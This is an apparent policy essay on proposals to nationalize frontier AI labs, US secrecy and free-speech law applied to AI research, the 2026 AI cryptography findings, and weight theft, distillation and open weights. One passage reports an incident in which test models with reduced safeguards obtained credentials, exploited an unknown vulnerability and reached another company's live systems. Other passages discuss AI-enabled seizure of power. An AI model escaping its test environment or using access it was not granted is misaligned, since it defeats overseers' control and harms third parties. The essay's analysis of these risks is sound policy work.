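Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. It comes closer to nationalization than any other bill, but it would require only a study of the idea. The bill would create an Energy Department program to test advanced AI systems. The program would also propose options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures," in case artificial superintelligence "seems likely to arise."

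The clause would require the energy secretary to send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight within 360 days of enactment. It would not give the department power to seize anything, and Congress would need to pass another law to act on the recommendation. Biometric Update, a trade publication, says the clause may be the bill's most controversial. Congress had not passed the bill by February 2026.

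In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) wants the government to go much further. He starts with a draft bill that Anthropic supports. He says it would let regulators block a model if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people. That reading is unfair because a threshold for blocking releases does not make smaller harms legal.

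Ackerman's next argument is better. Some AI researchers believe their work could kill everyone, and many outsiders suspect that such warnings are marketing. The public cannot tell which is true because it cannot see inside the laboratories. Ackerman concludes that in either case the present owners should not control the technology. This argument supports government inspection at least as much as government ownership.

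Many readers thought Ackerman's nationalization proposal was a bailout. They were thinking of France, which paid owners large sums when it nationalized companies in the 1980s. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replied that the owners "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it." But the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes. OpenAI alone would cost $852 billion at its March valuation, so a lawful takeover would be very expensive unless the company was failing.

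Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders, who co-wrote a book about AI and democracy, address that situation in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They share Senator Bernie Sanders's worry about concentrated power but rejected his 50% plan in June, in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*. Two months later, they argued that a nationalized developer could align its models with democratic values instead of profits.

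Socialists disagree about whether public ownership would change much. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for taking more than half of the companies. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) objects that AI is designed to cheapen labor and concentrate power, and would still do both under public ownership. Ackerman might answer that a public owner can choose different projects. He has suggested using a takeover to shift the surveillance and AI industries from military to civilian work, the opposite of what Aschenbrenner wants from the state.

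None of these proposals fully explains who would control and use the models, so some entries in this table are inferences.

| | Who holds the weights? | Who can use the research agents? | What can the companies still sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public stake | The companies | Customers, as now | Everything, unless the public's representatives block it |
| Contracts and emergency powers | The companies, unless a contract gives the government a copy | The government first, then customers | Whatever capacity is left |
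| Merged project | A joint venture at guarded sites | Project staff and government agencies | Older models at first, civilian products later |
| Outright ownership | The government | Whoever the government allows | Whatever the government chooses to offer |

### Running a seized laboratory without its staff

A government can seize computers and files, but it cannot force researchers to keep working, and much of what they know is not written down. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* treats this knowledge as central to whether nationalization can work. If a seized lab's staff left for a competitor, the government would still have that month's best model, but it might be unable to build the next one.

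Research agents could remove this obstacle. Aschenbrenner suggests in a footnote that a chief executive with superintelligence could seize power without employees' help, because AI would already have automated most of their work. The same reasoning applies to a government that has seized a laboratory. If agents can do the research, officials need only the weights, the chips and a few loyal operators.

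Agents are not good enough for this yet. Suppose a project needs ten tasks in a row, each of which agents finish 46% of the time, as OpenAI's did on tasks of two to four hours. If failures are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of finishing the project is

0.46^10 ≈ 0.0004

or about 1 in 2,400. If their success rate rose to 95%, the chance would be about 60%. Agents can retry some failed tasks, and the government could hire new researchers, so a real takeover would go better than this. But a laboratory without engineers might have trouble just keeping its service online, since OpenAI's agents failed most complex coding jobs on the software for that.

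Automation would also weaken the safeguard that researchers provide when they can refuse an order or resign. Today, their employer has to take their objections seriously because they are hard to replace. Aschenbrenner himself counts generals who refuse illegal orders among the checks that make government control of powerful weapons acceptable. If obedient AI systems did most of the work, this check would be much weaker in both government and private laboratories. Automation would therefore make a seizure both more practical and more dangerous.

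### The cost of a modern Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026. At that rate, the four companies would spend $35 billion about every 17 days, though not all of it on AI.

Adjusting for the growth of the economy changes the comparison only a little. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of annual US output. The same share today would be about $125 billion, roughly a sixth of what the four companies planned to spend.

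In the 1940s, the Manhattan Project built a nuclear industry where none existed, but an AI project of similar size would be smaller than the private industry it was supposed to lead. To get ahead, the government would have to spend far more or take over chips and data centers that companies already own. Serious plans therefore rely more on mergers, priority orders or seizure than on building a new laboratory.

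The largest existing federal program, the Genesis Mission, has much more modest aims. Trump launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025. He told the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and federal scientific data in one platform, train scientific models there, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes the mission as a joint effort of 15 federal agencies, industry, universities and the national laboratories.

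The Genesis Mission is a government program for research agents, but its purpose is to study subjects such as fusion energy and new materials, not to build a national AGI. Participating companies keep their own models and can sell them elsewhere. Ackerman sees it as a subsidy because it gives AI companies public data for training. The program might still make a later national project easier, since officials would already have run research agents on government computers.

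### Innovation, politics and free speech

Adam Thierer opposes every version of state ownership. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization and public stakes in companies "soft" nationalization, and thinks both would replace competition with political choices about which companies and methods deserve support. Several of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago, and he doubts that officials would have picked them.

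He takes a warning from the economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the agency that set American airline routes and fares in the 1970s. Kahn observed that regulators responsible for an industry's performance come to protect the companies already in it, and he decided that the only cure was to abolish his own agency. If a public commission owned half of every large AI company, it would have a financial reason to discourage new ones.

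Supporters can reply that competition is already limited, because few companies can afford to train a leading model. Aschenbrenner expected only two or three leading players, and his example of bomber technology later used in airliners shows that a government project can produce technology for a competitive market. But a merged AI project would start without domestic rivals, which Boeing had in the airliner business.

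Thierer also argues that state control would weaken the United States against China, because private investment has been America's main advantage. Sanders points to public funds in Norway and Alaska that have made money for citizens. The comparison is weaker than it seems because those funds invest oil income in many companies, while his commission would help run the companies it owned.

David Sacks called Sanders's proposal for government equity a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). He warned that nationalization would speed up a fusion of companies and government that is already under way, and could lead to "Central Government AI" with great power over information. A week later, he defended the export order against Anthropic's models, so he doesn't object to all forms of state control.

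Thierer shares the concern about speech. A government that partly owned a chatbot could influence how it answers political questions. One reply is that the government already pressures AI companies through secret letters and unpublished lists, and a Senate-confirmed commission might at least be more open about it. Sanders's seven commissioners would also find it harder than a single cabinet secretary to issue a sudden order on a Friday evening.

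However, because Anthropic is privately owned, it could go to court when the Pentagon retaliated against it, and it won one of its two cases. The managers of a state-owned developer could hardly sue their owner over how it used the models. Thierer prefers to address AI's risks and profits through general regulation and broad taxes, which would raise money for the public without giving officials votes on what the models may say.

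### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research institute Forethought, found the effects of merging Western projects very unclear but leaned against it, mainly because one project would concentrate power. Several companies compete for customers, can expose one another's failures, and have to share more of what they build with the rest of society than a single project would.

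Merging American AI projects into one would stop the companies from racing each other, which might allow more caution, but it could also alarm China and intensify its race with the United States. The government would have only one project to guard, though foreign spies might try harder to get into it. Forethought considered it more useful to improve safeguards that would help with or without a merger than to campaign for one.

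Aschenbrenner would answer that several private projects would put comparable power in the hands of executives whom voters cannot remove. Democracies control armies, which are also dangerous, through courts, legislatures and military tradition rather than by having many private armies. This is a good reason for public oversight of superintelligence but a weaker one for merging the companies now, because courts and the legislature can oversee five companies as well as one. He also wanted the Senate to confirm the national project's leaders, since Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project. He admitted that hardly anyone had worked out how the checks would operate.

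A single project would clearly make it easier to control access to research agents. A foreign laboratory that lost access to Fable 5 in June could turn to OpenAI, but if the United States had only one developer, a laboratory it refused would have only foreign models to use. An American start-up that the project refused would be in the same position, which is Forethought's concern about concentrated power.

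### Provoking rivals

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a national race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, China would have a strong reason to stop an American project by force before it finished. Katzke and Futerman add that a race would leave less time to ensure the AI stays under control, and that a winning project could gather enough power to undermine American democracy.

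They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. The payoffs below are illustrative and show the United States' side. China's are the same with the roles swapped.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3 | 0 |
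| United States races | 2 | 1 |

Racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint here because the winner might lose control of its own AI. If p is the chance that China holds back, restraint is worth 3p to the United States, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Restraint is better when

3p > p + 1, so p > 1/2

A public crash program would make the United States and China each less likely to expect restraint from the other. China would then have more reason to race, which would give the United States more reason to continue.

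The argument depends on the payoff for racing while the other country holds back. If American leaders believed they could control superintelligence and use it to dominate China, they might put that payoff at 4, which would make racing the better choice whatever China did. Aschenbrenner thinks China will start a major effort anyway once it understands the technology, and that a clear American lead would allow time for safety work. Hendrycks and colleagues agree with Katzke and Futerman about the danger of attack, but expect the threat of sabotage to restrain both countries even if they don't trust each other.

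Either country would also struggle to check that the other was holding back, since research agents run in ordinary data centers. A single national project in each country might make this easier, because an agreement would need to cover only two organizations instead of many companies. The US government declares on its official AI website that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" and that it intends to win, but the work is still divided among private companies.

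## Secrecy orders and free-speech limits

A government can order or ask researchers not to publish their discoveries, even if it does not own their laboratory. The United States has several ways to do this, all older than modern AI, and it tried most of them on cryptography between the 1970s and the 1990s. The dispute over these controls returned in late 2026, when AI models found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

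### What officials can keep secret

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials can classify information if its release could damage national security. The government must own or control the information, or someone must have produced it for the government. A contract is the usual way to meet this condition. If the Pentagon pays OpenAI to train a model on secret data, officials can classify the weights, the methods OpenAI develops for the job and whatever the model discovers. They can't use the order to classify a model that OpenAI built with its own money.

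The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on making the nuclear material they need, and on using that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. The Energy Department holds that this includes private work. On that reading, a physicist who works out a bomb design at home has created restricted data, even if no official has seen it. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

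If a research agent designed part of a warhead, the design would be restricted data on this reading, no matter who owned the agent. Weights that could reliably reproduce the design might count too, although that would be a new use of the act. A better way to train language models would not count, because it is not about nuclear weapons. Congress would have to pass a similar law for AI to cover it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the act as the main precedent for such a law, comparing chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science.

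The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private inventors, but only through the patent system. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, normally for a renewable one-year term. An inventor who complies can claim compensation, but violating the order can lead to loss of patent rights and up to two years in prison. The Federation of American Scientists, which collects the patent office's figures, counted just over 6,000 orders in force in 2022.

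AI developers can avoid the act by not applying for patents. They usually keep training methods as trade secrets anyway, and weights are not the sort of thing people patent. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that an inventor must be human, so nobody can patent something a research agent invented without a human contribution. Nobody can patent a purely mathematical discovery either, such as a weakness in a cipher.

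The government can also ask researchers to keep results secret. Mark and Scher recount how, from 1940, before the United States had a bomb project, Leo Szilard and other physicists chose to hold back papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists also measured graphite, got the wrong answer, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Voluntary secrecy can cover any result, but it works only if everyone close to the result agrees.

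| | Weights | Training methods | A research agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | If the government owns or controls them, or paid for them | Same | Same |
| Atomic Energy Act | Perhaps, if they contain nuclear weapon designs | No | If it concerns nuclear weapons or material |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Hardly ever | If someone applies for a patent | If a human inventor applies for a patent |
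| Voluntary review | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees |

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979, the government used the Atomic Energy Act against the press. The journalist Howard Morland had used unclassified documents and interviews to work out roughly how a hydrogen bomb functions, and *The Progressive*, a small Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish his article. The Energy Department said the article contained restricted data, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, stopped publication.

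Lawyers call such an order a prior restraint because it forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward. American courts rarely allow one. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in the majority would have accepted a ban only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. Warren thought the hydrogen bomb article met that test.

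The ban on *The Progressive*'s article lasted about six months. In September, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from an amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. No appeals court ruled, so it is still uncertain whether the Constitution allows the government to suppress facts that a private person has worked out alone.

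The case is a better precedent for suppressing a recipe for a weapon than a training method. Mark and Scher think that a scheme for classifying AI research would be a prior restraint of the same kind, and that courts would presume it unconstitutional. The scheme's defenders would have to show that dangerous AI meets the test of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A method that makes training 20% cheaper might contribute to a disaster years later, after many other people's decisions, so it would be hard to call the harm immediate. Mark and Scher add that courts may protect commercial research less than academic research.

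The leading AI companies would have little reason to bring such a case, since they want to keep their methods secret too. A challenge would more likely come from a university, a developer that publishes its work, or a researcher who has left one of the companies.

### Cryptography from 1977 to 2000

The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had cryptography largely to itself until the 1970s. Academics then invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. In July 1977, an NSA employee writing in his own name warned a professional engineering society that publishing such work might violate arms-export law. MIT researchers waited several months to mail out their paper on RSA, the best-known public-key system.

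In April 1978, the patent office issued secrecy orders for two private inventions. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed an encryption device. Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had designed a cheap voice scrambler. Davida and Nicolai protested publicly, and the government lifted Davida's order within about two months and Nicolai's within about six.

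The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, then tried persuasion. The American Council on Education set up a study group, which recommended in 1981 that researchers send their cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could suggest changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers sent in their papers, and the field continued to publish.

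The government was still issuing ill-judged secrecy orders in 1987, when it imposed one on three Israeli computer scientists, Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir. They had used zero-knowledge proofs to design a way for people to prove who they are without revealing a password, and had already presented the work at public conferences. The government soon withdrew the order.

By the 1990s, encryption was spreading as software, and the government relied mainly on export law. The State Department classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could fairly easily export products with keys of 40 bits, but usually not longer ones. A key of *n* bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second. To try every 40-bit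 key, it would have needed

2^40 / (9 × 10^10) ≈ 12 seconds

A foreign customer who cared about security therefore had every reason to buy from someone else.

The rules also treated the same code differently in print and on disk. In 1994, the State Department told Philip Karn, an engineer, that he could freely export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which includes source code for several ciphers. But he needed a license to export a floppy disk containing the same code.

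Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in 1995. He wanted to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle as a paper and as source code, and the State Department had told him he needed a license. A district court ruled that source code is speech and that the license requirement was a prior restraint. In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, two to one. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The panel limited its ruling to source code, which people can read, and left open whether object code is also speech.

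The full Ninth Circuit then withdrew the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case. Before it could, the Commerce Department, which had taken over most encryption controls in 1996, relaxed them. From January 2000, anyone could post encryption source code online after notifying the government, and companies could sell most encryption products abroad after a technical review. Bernstein's case ended in 2003 without a final ruling, so, as Mark and Scher point out, it is not binding precedent. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide whether the export rules violated the amendment.

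The government probably relaxed the controls as much for commercial as for constitutional reasons, because American software companies were losing sales to foreign suppliers of strong encryption. The controls had slowed the adoption of good encryption for years but had not stopped the knowledge behind it from spreading.

### The December 2026 request

Those disputes were mostly about making codes, but the 2026 dispute was about breaking them. Anthropic published some of its models' findings in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. On November 30, Anthropic also published an attack that a quantum computer could use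 on some systems built on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), this attack would take astronomical resources to threaten systems in use.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testers that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether they all did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

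The New York Times reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The request reportedly came weeks before the public heard of it. The NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

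On December 2, the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer systems that should resist quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each company's researchers had independently discovered flaws in the mathematics behind some internet cryptography. By their account, the flaws leave the US government's post-quantum standards intact and put nobody in immediate danger. The companies now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

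They did not announce a pause, but they said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

This goes further than a secrecy order on the findings would have. If a research agent finds a weakness, another copy of the agent can probably find it again, so hiding the result achieves little unless the developer also stops customers' agents from looking for it. In 1978, the government could try to silence Davida, but it could not make every other mathematician worse at cryptography, as a developer can, in effect, do to its own models. Some of the harm falls on honest cryptographers, who may find that the best research tools won't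 help them test a new design.

The government would have struggled to compel any of this under the secrecy laws. The discoveries had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, nobody could patent them, and they seem to have come from the companies' own work. Export law might have helped a little, because the US control list includes products for defeating encryption and the unpublished technology for developing them. The Commerce Department could therefore have restricted which foreigners saw the findings, but it could not have stopped American staff from continuing the research.

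Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, objected to slowing such research. She welcomes closer coordination between laboratories, intelligence agencies and academics, and accepts that researchers may have to delay publishing an attack while others repair the systems it threatens. But people trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed. Nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

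Her distinction between delaying disclosure and delaying discovery is a good one here because a fix exists. The post-quantum standards are already available, and the companies' early discovery gives everyone time to adopt them. Officials' fear of theft is still reasonable, because a discovery that exists only on a company's computers can be stolen before the fixes are finished. That risk is a better reason to keep the team small and improve security than to stop the work. Her distinction would be harder to apply to a discovery that had no fix.

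### Are weights speech?

A secrecy law for AI would have to specify what it covered, and courts might treat a file of weights differently from a research paper. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Rozenshtein (2024) gives the main reason in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. Someone can learn how Snuffle works by reading Bernstein's source code, but would learn little by reading the 2.8 trillion numbers in Kimi K3's weights.

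An essay in Lawfare argues the opposite, that large language models are models of expressive activity and so have a good claim to count as "pure speech." Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which allows a restriction only if it is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling purpose.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, focuses on model outputs. He argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's limits. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot's opinion about the best Beatle is not really a message from one human to another, but it accepts that some AI laws could still violate the First Amendment.

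Barthold's argument about readers is stronger against limits on public release than against limits on exports. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a laboratory in Shanghai could not bring a First Amendment claim if the US government denied it an American model. An American company that wanted to publish weights for everyone could bring one, as could its American readers. Harvard Law Review notes that the export rules' exclusion for widely available software already reflects the value of free access to information. Legion LegalTech similarly argued in its abandoned suit over the June 2026 order that the model was itself protected informational material.

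Even if courts treated model weights as speech, the government might still be able to restrict their release. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to have an important purpose and not restrict much more speech than necessary. A license requirement for weights that can help build a bioweapon would have a fair chance of meeting that standard, but a requirement based on a model's political answers would not.

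Open weights are the hardest case for the government because a rule against publishing them restricts Americans as well as foreigners. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left only a narrow path to regulating them.

### Safeguards for a licensing scheme

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any scheme for licensing model weights should include First Amendment protections from the start, because nobody knows whether weights are speech. If courts later decide that they are, the scheme has a better chance of surviving a legal challenge.

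The Supreme Court described the basic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. Under the ruling, the board could delay a film only briefly before going to court, the court had to decide promptly, and the board had to prove that the film was unprotected speech. In later cases, the Court also required clear standards, so that officials could not refuse a permit because they disliked the applicant. In 1999, the Ninth Circuit panel faulted the encryption rules on much the same grounds.

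A clear standard for weights could be a published test of whether a model helps amateurs make biological weapons. The unpublished federal framework of August 2026 gives developers no such standard. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the framework a de facto licensing system and asks whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Deadlines matter more for AI than they did for films. If the time horizons of the best models double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, then during a three-month review they grow by a factor of

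2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8

If a developer waits three months for a license, competitors may have overtaken its model by then. Court review would require a change in the law, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's licensing decisions from the usual procedures for challenging an agency. A judge could examine secret test results in private, as Warren did with secret evidence about the hydrogen bomb.

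Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licensing scheme with suitable safeguards, even if models count as speech. They think Congress would have to authorize the scheme, and they worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI.

None of these safeguards helps a developer that gives in to a private request. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models in reviews the public knows little about. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that informal pressure by a Rhode Island commission was unconstitutional censorship. The commission had sent book distributors "advisory" notices about objectionable books and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. An AI company could make a similar argument if officials backed a request to stop research with the threat of another export order. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead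 described their work with the government as close cooperation.

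## How research capability spreads despite the controls

A foreign laboratory that cannot buy or license an American research agent can still get much of the same ability by stealing a closed model's weights, training its own model on a closed model's answers, downloading an open-weight model, or learning from the people and papers that explain how to build one. Export licenses do little to prevent any of these, so most of the protection has to come from developers' own defenses, criminal law and limits on chips.

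### Theft of weights

A rival can get a leading closed model without delay only by stealing it. The stolen model could even be stronger than any that paying customers can use, because developers keep some of their strongest models unreleased, as Anthropic did in autumn 2026.

In 2024, RAND set out five security levels for model weights. Each level describes the attacker that a developer's defenses should be able to stop and gives a rough budget for the attack.

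| Level | Attacker | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

RAND thought that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that getting there would take years and need help from government security agencies.

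Anthropic has claimed much less than that. In May 2025, it adopted a standard, close to level 3, meant to stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders or states that target the company. In their December 2026 statement on cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had tightened security around their most capable models.

An accident in July 2026 gives some reason to doubt developers' defenses. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that OpenAI was testing several models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Nobody stole any weights from OpenAI in that incident, but a company that misjudges how well its test systems are isolated may also misjudge how easily outsiders can break into them.

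License requirements don't stop people from stealing model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule's security conditions covered only copies sent abroad, and BIS has repealed them. Those conditions did address the real problem of trusted recipients leaking weights. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

American courts can punish thieves whom the police can arrest. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers. Chip controls also limit what a thief can do with a stolen model. A few dozen chips are enough to run a copy, but running thousands of research agents at once takes far more.

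### Distillation through a paid service

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, can give a laboratory part of a closed model's ability without its weights. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting its models' answers. Fortune (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. CyberScoop attributes 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

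In June, Anthropic described a larger campaign, which it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives the figures as 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. Over those 45 days, the average account made about

28,800,000 / (25,000 × 45) ≈ 26 exchanges a day

A busy programmer might use the models as heavily, so Anthropic could not rely on spotting unusually heavy users and had to find patterns across accounts. Only one of the misuse cases in the threat report that Anthropic (2026) published in September involved its Fable or Mythos models, although Fable had been on sale for only part of the period the report covered.

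The US government has responded mainly with warnings. In April, the White House promised in a memo to share intelligence with developers and help them improve their defenses. The memo was not binding and carried no sanctions, according to The Next Web. The same month, a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of the companies responsible and authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

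In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when covert, industrial-scale distillation became intellectual property theft (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)). On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. MeriTalk reports that the agencies accused them of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

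China's commerce ministry replied that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). By mid-October, the United States had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

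A listing would probably not stop the practice. The Entity List restricts exports, and BIS has not normally treated the use of a hosted model as an export. A listing would make it harder for these companies to buy chips, but they could still use fraudulent accounts to hide their identity. Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025, for other reasons, and has since released some of the best open-weight models.

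Developers' technical defenses seem to work better. Zhou describes safeguards that Anthropic introduced in October to make its models' reasoning harder to extract. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One source told The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026) that the delay was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. This is one anonymous account of one model, but it is the most direct evidence that any measure against distillation has slowed a Chinese laboratory.

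How much that matters depends on how heavily Chinese progress relies on distillation. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a US official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. The article also describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one of the papers, a university team improved an Alibaba model using only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, which a developer with millions of customers is unlikely to notice.

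The same team warned that developers who rely heavily on distillation could become dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Distillation can help a laboratory catch up but cannot by itself put it ahead. Distillation is therefore less of a threat to a government that wants to stay ahead than theft of training methods would be.

### Open weights

Downloading an open-weight model is legal, usually free and impossible to reverse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers can seldom enforce their licenses. Meta banned military use of its open models, but people allegedly used them for the Chinese military.

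No American control applies to published weights. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted them, and the voluntary framework of August 2026 so far does not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. China's draft would require developers to report new releases but would license them automatically.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work on open weights, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. American law now provides few such chokepoints. Before training, the November 2026 rule can limit the chips that a Chinese developer rents. The government could also try to stop an American developer from publishing weights, which would raise the free-speech problems described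 above, but it has no such power over Moonshot AI.

After a model's weights are published, a government can still regulate companies that run the model for others. Kimi K3 is too large for an ordinary computer, so most people who want to use it will go through a hosting company or rent chips. American authorities could restrict hosting companies in the United States, but they could do little about a laboratory in Shanghai with a few dozen suitable chips of its own.

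*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open models may make the world less safe. Most countries cannot train a leading model, and many have no data centers with suitable chips. Gomes expects that countries that lose access to open models without getting a supervised alternative would depend more on foreign cloud companies, use unapproved tools, or turn to suppliers outside Western regulation. Authorities would then see less of what people do with AI.

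Gomes draws much of the evidence from other controls. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions, but not that restricting open weights would increase the total risk. Some people would give up, and others would get a weaker model.

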